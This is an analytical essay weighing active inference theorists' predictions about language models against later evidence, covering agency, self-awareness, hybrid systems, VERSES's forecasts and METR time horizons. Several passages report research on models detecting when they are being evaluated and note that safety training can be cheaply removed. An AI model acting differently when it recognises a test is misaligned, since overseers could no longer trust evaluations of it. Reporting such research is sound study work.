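Language-model systems have become far more agentic since 2023, but developers deliberately trained them by reward to finish long tasks with tools. Developers would have expected that training to increase agency on any theory. The commercial incentives that the paper forecast therefore made its forecast about the mechanism harder to test, because it is hard to tell whether agency would have emerged without that training.

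Reward and prediction error can recommend opposite actions. To illustrate its method, Cursor described a scheme that gives 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one they reject and 0 for staying silent. Under this scheme a suggestion is worth making if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Now take two suggestions, one that programmers accept 5% of the time and one that they accept 60% of the time:

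| Chance of acceptance | Expected reward | Expected surprise at the reaction (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.35 | 0.67 |

A model trained with this reward will make the better suggestion. A system that acted only to make its input predictable would make the bad one, because it could be almost certain that the suggestion would be rejected.

Active inference avoids this result by giving the system preferences. In the interview, Kulveit explained that without them an active inference system would explore a little and then make its surroundings more predictable. Evolution gives animals these preferences as fixed priors, such as an expected body temperature of 37°C. Filan pointed out that pre-training has no equivalent. Kulveit agreed, and suggested that later training partly supplies such priors by fixing the model's beliefs about what a helpful assistant would say. Filan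 was doubtful, since people could remove the safety training from a large model for under $100. Kulveit conceded that these priors are shallower than a human's, which are present from the start and shape everything a person learns.

If reward installs priors, however, the theory loses its distinctive forecast, because earning reward and fulfilling predictions then lead to the same behaviour.

A language model's published text could still reduce prediction error by bringing the world closer to the model's predictions. Suppose 10% of human writers explain compound interest by comparing it to a snowball, while a popular chatbot does so 60% of the time. If the chatbot writes 30% of the explanations in the next training set, the snowball's share rises to 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 25%, and the next model learns to expect the comparison more often.

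But ordinary next-token training treats the text as fixed, so it doesn't favour a chatbot that spreads its phrases over one that doesn't. The phrases spread for the same reason that a popular textbook's examples do. The pull would become a drive only if some process selected models for their influence on later data. Continuous learning might provide such a process, so it is worth watching, but the cases above don't show this happening.

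### Self-awareness

The prediction about self-awareness rests on a thought experiment. Someone sees the world only through dozens of security cameras in a building and wants to know which person on screen is them. The quickest way to find out is to wave. By analogy, a system that only receives input has little need for a concept of itself, but one that sees the results of its actions needs to represent their cause. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expected tighter loops to increase self-awareness, in the functional sense of a system knowing what it is and what situation it is in.

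Filan answered that the person could instead look for the desk with all the monitors on it. Kulveit agreed that there were other ways, such as knowing that you are wearing a blue coat, but thought they were slower and less reliable. A language model that has read a lot about chatbots can likewise work out that it is probably one. Supporting the prediction therefore requires showing that a model's self-knowledge grew because it acted.

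In *Me, Myself, and AI*, Rudolf Laine and colleagues (2024) asked 16 language models more than 13,000 questions, such as whether they could perform a given action and whether a prompt came from a test or from real use. Models fine-tuned as assistants did better than their base models, although they had no such advantage on general knowledge. This fits the prediction, but the developers had also told the assistants what they were, so the assistants could have learned this without acting and observing the results.

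Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, ruled out that explanation by fine-tuning models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing the riskier of two gambles, with no text that described it. When asked about themselves, the models reported that they were inclined to take risks. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code reported that their code was insecure. The models learned these facts about themselves from a fixed set of examples, which is passive training, so this kind of self-knowledge doesn't require acting.

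Recognising a test does not seem to require it either, since anyone who has read enough artificial-looking tasks can learn to spot them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as the likelier test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing.

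The prediction fits the evidence better for introspection, where a model reports on its own internal state and can't get the answer from text. Jack Lindsey (2025) of Anthropic tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produces inside a model, added it while the model was doing something unrelated, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. The model succeeded if it reported an injection before its own words could have revealed the concept, and then named the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings, with no false alarms in the control trials. Base models often raised false alarms and did no better than chance overall.

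Something in post-training therefore matters, but post-training includes imitation of demonstrations as well as reinforcement learning. It also teaches a model to answer questions, so a base model might have the same access to its internal states but continue the text in some way other than answering.

The kitten carousel suggests how to separate these explanations. Researchers could train one copy of a base model by reinforcement learning on its own actions, and train a second copy to predict the first copy's recorded actions and their results, so that both see the same material but only the first produces it. If the first copy then did better on tests of introspection, acting would be the likely cause. None of the experiments above included such a comparison. Self-awareness has increased roughly as Kulveit and colleagues predicted, but the evidence that feedback from action caused the increase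 is weak.

### Adding expected free energy to a language model

Some researchers want to combine the two approaches, using a language model for knowledge and active inference for decisions. Wen (2025), in *The Missing Reward*, argues that reinforcement learning leaves people endlessly designing rewards. Wen proposes using a language model as the generative model, which experts had to write by hand as tables of probabilities in older active inference systems. The system would then pick the plan with the lowest expected free energy.

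Wen's example is a laboratory assistant whose enzyme mixture unexpectedly turns acidic. Measuring the acidity and correcting it slowly scores 0.2, asking a human scores 0.4, and adding a strong base at once scores 0.6. The assistant chooses the lowest score, so it measures first. Wen says it avoids a spill without anyone having designed a reward for this. But somebody had to give it a preference for avoiding spills and decide how much that counts against finishing the job, which is much the same work as designing a reward. The scores also depend on the accuracy of the language model's predictions, and an error of just over 0.2 in one score could change whether the assistant asks a human.

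*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) goes further by writing the agent's beliefs and preferences in English so that people can read them. The language model would reason about free energy in words, using two equivalent formulas, until both led to the same conclusion. The formulas always agree when calculated exactly, but two verbal arguments from the same model could agree because they share a mistake. Both of Wen's papers are conceptual. The second proposes experiments on the puzzles that preceded ARC-AGI-3 but runs none, and it describes its predictions as hypothetical.

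A more modest version has had some testing. Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, treat active inference as a way to decide when an assistant should ask a question before it starts work. In their simplest setting, asking is worthwhile if the expected information gain exceeds the penalty for asking, converted to the same units. They explicitly do not present this as a rival to reinforcement learning.

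The first experiment measured how well seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked questions unaided. In a version of Twenty Questions, the model had to identify a hidden item from a table by asking about one attribute at a time. With eight candidates left, a question that divides them evenly yields 1 bit of information, while one that singles out one candidate yields 0.54 bits on average. All the models steadily eliminated candidates but needed more questions than an optimal player. The models had no tools or scratchpad, so the result is weak evidence about an agent that could keep a list.

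In a separate experiment, an assistant had to write a product description without knowing whether the user wanted it formal or friendly, short or medium, and in bullet points or a paragraph. An assistant using a policy based on information per token could ask up to two questions first. It met the requirements in nine of 24 held-out tasks (37.5%), while an assistant that never asked questions met them in one (4.2%). The assistant that could ask questions used about twice as many tokens.

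However, Dutta and colleagues had to adjust the policy by hand, giving tone a low weight, because information gain doesn't measure usefulness. Each of the three questions would settle one choice between equally likely options and so provides the same information, but the program that checked the descriptions ignored tone.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest test of a hybrid in *Know You Before You Speak*. Their counselling system, PUMA, is built on small language models with 8 billion parameters. It estimates how ready a client is to change a habit, predicts how each possible response would affect the client, and chooses a response by expected free energy. With one of the two underlying models, 75.9% of simulated clients reached the stage of preparing to change, compared with 52% for the best rival, a language-model counsellor that didn't use this method.

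When Luo and colleagues switched off selection by expected free energy, the share fell from 75.9% to 62.1%, though PUMA still beat the rival. The percentages are consistent with a total of 29 simulated clients, so the difference would be four clients. Removing PUMA's running estimate of the client's state also lowered the share to 62.1%, so expected free energy was no more important than ordinary record-keeping.

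A language model played the clients, and there is some reason to distrust the scoring, because another language model rated the quality of PUMA's responses at 4.37, against 3.85 for real human counsellors. PUMA's formula also differs slightly from standard expected free energy. It favours actions that leave little uncertainty about the client's next state, whether by revealing something or by pushing the client into a predictable state. A blunt remark that reliably made people stop talking would score well on that term, and only the preference for progress would count against it.

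Using a language model to predict the results of actions doesn't require active inference. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) lists systems that do so for web browsing and reasoning, and describes one that forecasts the results of machine-learning experiments, then improves its forecasts using the outcomes of the few it runs. A fair test of a hybrid would give two agents the same language model, tools and budget, and have only one choose actions by expected free energy. PUMA's test with that component removed comes closest, but it involved conversations with simulated clients, and none of these hybrids has been compared with a leading tool-using agent on the tasks such agents normally do.

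## What the theorists predicted and what could have refuted them

Nobody has directly compared active inference systems with the best language-model agents, so people tend to judge the theory by how much language models can do without it. Whether this is fair depends on which claim they are judging. Friston and his co-authors have put forward a mathematical principle, theories of how particular brains and machines work, and opinions about language models. A result that refutes one of these may not affect the others.

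### The principle, its models and opinions about AI

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, call the free energy principle almost tautological and write that it is "not a falsifiable theory" about how things behave. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics. Many biological theories describe what things must do to exist, whereas the free energy principle starts from things that exist and describes what they must be doing.

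Physicists can use the principle of least action to work out the flight of a thrown ball, but only after they put in the ball's mass, its speed and the pull of gravity. Similarly, nobody can predict anything about a mouse from the free energy principle until they specify the mouse's generative model. According to Friston and colleagues, a researcher who chooses a generative model commits to a specific process theory, which an experiment can refute.

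The T-maze with a cue that is right 60% of the time shows how such a test could work. With the preferences used earlier, an active inference mouse that looks one step ahead enters the arm the cue indicates, because the 0.67 nats of information outweigh an expected loss of 0.6. If real mice stay where they are, this model of mice is wrong. But with preferences 15% stronger, the expected loss would be 0.69 and the model would correctly predict that the mouse stays. The result therefore counts against active inference only if the researchers had already measured how strong the mouse's preferences are, for instance in a maze without a cue.

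Claims about language models are further removed from the principle. Suppose a theorist had claimed in 2024 that no language model would ever work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by experimenting. To derive this from a theory of how mice choose actions, the theorist must also assume that only a system that minimises expected free energy can explore well, and that no amount of text or later training will give a language model that ability. By 2026, the leading models were working out such rules in ARC-AGI-3, so some part of the theorist's reasoning must have been wrong.

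Bayes' rule gives some idea of which part is more likely to be wrong. Suppose the theorist gave the process theory a probability of 0.9 and the extra assumptions a probability of 0.3, independently of each other. Together they ruled out the models' success, so the success eliminates that combination, which had a probability of 0.27. If success was equally likely in all the remaining cases, the probability of the process theory falls only from 0.90 to 0.86, while that of the extra assumptions falls from 0.30 to 0.04.

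The agent's success doesn't affect the free energy principle, because anyone who accepts the principle as a theorem can describe the agent as minimising free energy whether it succeeds or fails. For the same reason, the principle is not evidence that language models will fail at something.

### Whether least action is the right comparison

Some critics think comparing the free energy principle to the principle of least action is too generous. According to *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), least action is a claim about the world, because not every possible system obeys a law of this kind. If most physical systems had turned out not to obey one, least action would have failed as a description of nature, and its mathematics would be only a curiosity. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) makes the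 same argument and calls the claim behind least action "fundamentally empirical and falsifiable".

Both works suggest a closer match in Noether's theorem, which connects symmetries with conservation laws. For example, if the laws that govern an isolated system don't change over time, its total energy stays constant. The theorem would still be true in a universe whose laws changed every day, but it wouldn't imply that energy stays constant there. The free energy principle likewise connects two mathematical descriptions, one of how a system with a Markov blanket changes at a steady state and the other of a system that reduces its free energy.

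Friston and colleagues partly accept this criticism. In a footnote, they say that Noether's theorem may be the better analogy and credit the suggestion to Beren Millidge, whose objections to expected free energy came up earlier. They also allow that the principle may be falsifiable to the extent that its postulates refer to a specific class of real phenomena. For instance, it is an empirical question whether a developing embryo is close enough to a steady state for the mathematics to apply.

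The theorists' main defence is that researchers can use the principle to build models that do make predictions. This seems reasonable, since people don't object to calculus for being unfalsifiable. But it means that successful models can't confirm the principle either. If a model of mouse behaviour could have failed without counting against the principle, its success is evidence only for the model.

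In his debate with Friston, Summerfield objected that the principle may explain too much. According to The Agora Collective, he said that a theorist can put any value into the prior, so the framework doesn't help determine which values matter. Friston acknowledged in the debate that the principle makes no testable predictions by itself. Summerfield's objection is more serious for process theories, which are supposed to make predictions. For example, a researcher can strengthen the mouse's preferences after the fact.

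### A roadmap with dates

This group's most specific forecast is about its own technology. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022), a white paper from VERSES's research lab, describes five stages of AI. The timeframes below come from the paper's January 2024 revision.

| Stage | What a system at this stage does | Timeframe |
|---|---|---|
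| S0: Systemic | Maps inputs to outputs to optimise a fixed objective, as contemporary AI does | Already reached |
| S1: Sentient | Chooses actions for the information and preferred outcomes it expects | 6 months |
| S2: Sophisticated | Also takes into account what it will believe after acting | 1 year |
| S3: Sympathetic | Takes the perspective of its users and of other AI systems | 2 years |
| S4: Shared | Forms a collective intelligence with people and other systems | 8 years |

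"Sentient" here means only that a system responds to its senses. The white paper equates S2 with artificial general intelligence (AGI) and S4 roughly with superintelligence. Counting from the revision, S2 was due by January 2025 and S3 by January 2026, while S4 isn't due until 2032.

It is unclear exactly what was forecast to happen within a year. The same page lists both the theory and the proof of principle for S2 as "Established", so the one-year timeframe presumably refers to deployment at scale. But the definition of S2 also fits a simulated mouse that reads the cue because it anticipates what it will know afterwards. Researchers could already program such a mouse, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. The forecast was modest and may have come true if it meant only that more planners of this kind would come into use, but it was wrong if it meant that active inference would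 produce AGI in the usual sense within a year.

The white paper contains no forecast about language models that use tools, but Friston and his co-authors do write that AI will have moved closer to genuine intelligence when it "takes the initiative to ask us questions".

### The letter to OpenAI

On 19 December 2023, VERSES took out a full-page advertisement in *The New York Times*. In *An Open Letter to the Board of Directors at OpenAI*, the company invoked a clause in OpenAI's charter that commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. VERSES believed that it qualified. Wright (2023) reported this the same day in *Claiming 'significant breakthrough,' AI company seeks support from OpenAI*.

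The letter quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had said the month before that AGI would need another breakthrough. VERSES said it had recently made one that allowed active inference agents to match and often surpass the best deep learning systems with far less data. In its press release that day, VERSES (2023) said only that its agents "may soon be able to" do this. VERSES's later explanation, *The Science and Standards Behind the Breakthrough*, acknowledged that much of the work was still in progress and promised results over the following year.

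VERSES wrote that deep learning's shortcomings suggested it would not lead to AGI that is "adaptable, safe or sustainable". The letter gave no date, and the three adjectives make the prediction very hard to refute. If a language model matched people at every intellectual task but used an enormous amount of electricity, VERSES could still say that it wasn't sustainable. The letter also described active inference as complementary to language models and, like the white paper, made no forecast about what those models could do with tools.

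In the later explanation, VERSES made a more definite claim, that large networks "frozen" after training would not reach human-like AGI. It also pointed out that language models learn from far more text than a child hears, and considered this decisive against them as models of human intelligence, even if they had completely closed the gap in performance. That is a legitimate argument about how people learn, but it gives no reason to expect language models to perform badly.

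VERSES did commit to some tests. In its research roadmap, it wrote that other scientists had asked for benchmark results because mathematical proofs weren't enough, and it called this request fair. It planned to publish results on standard image tests in summer 2024, on Atari 100k in the second half of that year, and on Melting Pot in 2025. Atari 100k gives a system 100,000 steps of play to learn each of 26 video games, and Melting Pot tests how well several agents cooperate.

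In June 2025, VERSES added a list of achievements to the roadmap and said that it had kept its promises. One entry, from January 2025, announces human-level Atari play, slightly later than planned. Another announces AXIOM, which learned to play games that VERSES had designed. The list has no entry for Melting Pot, but half of 2025 remained. A general research announcement from August 2024 may cover the image tests. The list mentions OpenAI only as the maker of a model that VERSES's software had beaten at Mastermind.

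The company then ran out of money. VERSES (2026) announced in February that its founders, including Gabriel René, who had signed the letter, had resigned for personal reasons. In June, VERSES (2026) blamed the end of its AI research on limited capital, market conditions, the state of its product and the time it would take to earn revenue. Friston resigned as chief science officer. The next day the Cboe Canada exchange suspended trading in the company's shares, according to Stockwatch's *Verses AI suspended by Cboe* (2026), which put the company's market value at about C$3.7 million.

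VERSES did not cite a failed experiment as a reason for closing. Its results suggest that active inference can learn simple games efficiently, but they don't show whether it would have scaled up with as much funding as language models have attracted. The company's forecasts still turned out badly. In December 2023 it presented itself as close enough to AGI that OpenAI should stop competing with it, and two and a half years later it was doing no AI research.

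### Progress since the letter

Over the same period, language models became much more capable. METR measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-4, released nine months before VERSES's letter, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. This is more than 270 times GPT-4's horizon, and the models are about three years apart.

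A model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks of that length, and METR's tasks are mostly technical work with results that can be checked. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so Mythos Preview is at the limit of what it can reliably measure. In June, METR published a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol that it did not regard as robust, and it had published no newer one by early September.

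The time horizons are good evidence about what language models can do when they act through tools, but poor evidence about understanding and no evidence about whether anything is at stake for a model. A 2023 prediction that passive training would confine language models to short tasks would have been wrong, but it is hard to find an active inference theorist who made that prediction in writing.

### An essay on curious AI

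Friston made much more categorical claims in *The Infinity of the Brain and the Void of the Machine*, an essay he wrote with Ayush Prakash for *The Montréal Review* in July 2026. Prakash and Friston (2026) write that people act to make their predictions come true, and that "AI like Claude or ChatGPT will never do" this. They limit the claim to AI based on large language models. Prakash is a writer and the chief of staff of New Sapience, a company that builds a different kind of AI, and Friston was by then chief scientist of another company, Stanhope AI.

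In their essay, Prakash and Friston say that a chatbot can't notice that people are frustrated and decide to write better. They claim that AI systems never make better decisions after a mistake because their world model never updates, and that in fact these systems have no world model. They add that reading their essay won't change a machine at all.

Most of these are wrong as claims about behaviour. A chatbot will usually shorten its answers if a user complains about their length, and a coding agent that sees a test fail can change the code so that the test passes. Cursor updated its model's weights using programmers' reactions to its suggestions. The Othello network was small and its world very simple, but it shows that training on recorded sequences can produce a world model.

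The remark about the machine that reads the essay is more accurate. In most current systems, reading a text doesn't change the weights. But an agent that keeps notes could work differently the next day because of what it read, and a later model might be trained on the essay.

Prakash and Friston leave open the possibility of curious AI, but they think it would require replacing reinforcement learning with active inference, so that a system judged possible futures by how much uncertainty they would resolve as well as by reward. They also name a sign of success: "We will know it has arrived when your AI starts prompting you". This resembles the sign in the 2022 white paper and Friston's condition in August 2025 that a language model should issue the prompts itself.

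The sign is hard to apply because "prompting" covers different things. A calendar program that sends a reminder prompts its user without being curious. An assistant that asks whether a product description should be formal or friendly in some sense seeks an answer, but only to finish a job the user gave it. A more interesting case would be an agent that noticed, while looking for something else, that two of its user's files conflicted, and asked which was right. Even then, one would have to check that its developers hadn't instructed it to report discrepancies.

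### How the claims have fared

The table lists seven of the group's claims, along with one from Kulveit and his co-authors, who applied the same theory more favourably to language models.

| Claim | Who and when | What would have counted against it | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active inference will reach the stage equated with AGI within a year | Friston and colleagues, January 2024 revision | No such system by January 2025 | None appeared | Refuted, if AGI has its usual meaning |
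| Active inference will match or beat deep learning on standard benchmarks with far less data | VERSES, for 2024 and 2025 | Worse results, or none, on the tests it named | Good results on simple games, some of VERSES's own design | Supported for simple games, otherwise untested |
| Deep learning will not lead to "adaptable, safe or sustainable" AGI | VERSES, December 2023 | Not specified | Time horizons rose from minutes to at least 16 hours | Untestable as stated |
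| Developers will tighten the loop between what models do and what they learn from | Kulveit and colleagues, November 2023 | Models that still got no feedback from their actions years later | Tool loops and training by reward became common | Supported, though feedback after release grew slowly |
| Intervening in the world is essential to genuine understanding | Pezzulo and colleagues, 2024 | A passive learner that understands, by an agreed test | Passively trained networks learned to experiment, but nobody has agreed on a test | Untestable as stated |
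| Language models cannot choose what to read or ignore | Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, August 2025 | A model that selects its own sources | Systems with search tools already did so | Refuted for those systems, true of pre-training |
| AI based on language models never makes better decisions after a mistake | Prakash and Friston, July 2026 | An agent that corrects an error and then does better | Agents do this within a task, and some developers retrain models on feedback | Refuted |
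| Curious AI will have arrived when it starts prompting its user | Prakash and Friston, July 2026 | A system that prompts its user without being curious | Reminders do this, but the authors presumably meant something else | Untestable as stated |

The refuted claims are mostly the blunt ones, and two of them come from a company's white paper and a magazine essay. The more hedged claims that Pezzulo and colleagues made in *Grounded world models* are harder to refute, which is partly to their credit. But none of these texts names a task that a language model with tools would be unable to do by a certain date. The essay covers such systems only implicitly, by referring to AI based on language models.

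### When a system succeeds after all

A theorist can respond, with some justification, that a capable language-model agent is no longer passive. Pezzulo, Clark and others said that action was what language models lacked. Developers then had models act during training and use, and the models became much better at long tasks. If the original claim was about base models, success in a different kind of system doesn't refute it, and may even support the idea that action matters.

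This defence requires a definition of "passive" that doesn't depend on the result. The coding agent that did fairly well on SWE-bench Verified before any reinforcement learning was trained passively but could act during the test. It is a counterexample to the claim that passive training prevents competence. A theorist can accommodate it by claiming only that a system must be able to act while it works, but this gives up the argument about training.

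The defence that the successful systems aren't passive is empty if "passive" means whatever the unsuccessful systems had in common. Friston also can't use it, because he described current AI as fundamentally passive in May 2026, when language-model agents were already working through tasks many hours long.

A theorist may instead accept that a system acts effectively but deny that its agency is authentic. That is a fair point if "authentic" has a testable definition, and Prakash and Friston partly provide one. They require an agent to choose among alternative futures, value resolving uncertainty as well as reward, represent how confident it is, and model the consequences of its actions. Researchers could look for each of these in a language-model agent and might find only some.

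But the essay also calls for systems that have stakes and bear the consequences of their own mistakes. This may matter when deciding whether a machine deserves rights or can take responsibility, but it doesn't help predict what the machine will do. Suppose two agents run a warehouse equally well, ask equally good questions and recover equally quickly from errors. If a theorist calls only one of them an authentic agent because it can suffer, that may be true, but no record from the warehouse could confirm or refute it.

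If excellent performance wouldn't show that a chatbot has authentic agency, poor performance can't show that it lacks it. Anyone who takes this position therefore can't count chatbots' invented facts as evidence, though Prakash and Friston mention them as a sign of what chatbots lack. VERSES's argument about children and data would hold even if language models performed perfectly, so their poor performance doesn't support it either.

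Using both defences would protect the view from any result. A language model that failed would confirm that passive systems are limited, while one that succeeded would count either as no longer passive or as not really an agent. Theorists can avoid this by saying beforehand which systems a claim covers and what those systems will be unable to do.

### Two experiments that could separate the views

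One experiment would test whether a language-model agent explores out of curiosity, without being asked. Researchers could send the agent to fetch an invoice from an unfamiliar digital archive. Once it has the invoice, they would tell it that it may look around or stop, and that it loses 0.1 points for each folder it opens. The agent would keep its notes, but wouldn't know that a later job depends on how the archive is organised.

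Suppose each folder would answer one question about the archive that has two equally likely answers, which provides 0.69 nats of information. If one point counts as one nat of preference, an active inference agent has an expected free energy of −0.59 for opening a folder and 0 for stopping, so it opens the folder. An agent that values only points and expects no further work would stop. Some folders would contain only random digits. A curious agent should stop reading these once it has recognised that the digits are random, whereas an agent that opens folders out of habit would keep reading them.

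If Prakash and Friston are right that no AI based on language models can be curious, such an agent should either stop or read the random digits as readily as everything else. Summerfield, who thinks the models are incomplete rather than wrong in principle, would presumably expect an agent with enough memory and practice to explore selectively. The agent needs permission to look around because developers often train agents not to do things that users haven't requested, and obedience could otherwise be mistaken for a lack of curiosity. Researchers would also have to vary the penalty for exploring, since an agent that expects more work later has a good reason to explore even if it is only trying to earn points.

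A different experiment would test VERSES's claim about frozen networks by having two copies of the same model work in a simulated office for 200 days. The office would have 300 unwritten rules that contradict common practice, such as sending small invoices to the warehouse instead of the accounts department, and the copies could discover them only by making mistakes. Both copies would keep the same kind of notes, but the developers would leave one copy's weights fixed and update the other's every night using the day's work.

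The researchers would count how often each copy broke a rule it had already discovered. Small lapses would show up clearly, because if a typical job involves ten rules, an agent that remembers each one 99% of the time gets 90% of jobs right, but one that remembers each 95% of the time gets only 60% right. If VERSES was right, the frozen copy should fall further behind as its notes grow longer. If the two copies did equally well, good notes would be an adequate substitute for changing the weights, at least for this kind of work. The experiment should run until the notes exceed what the model can read at once, because a frozen model has little difficulty following rules it can still read.
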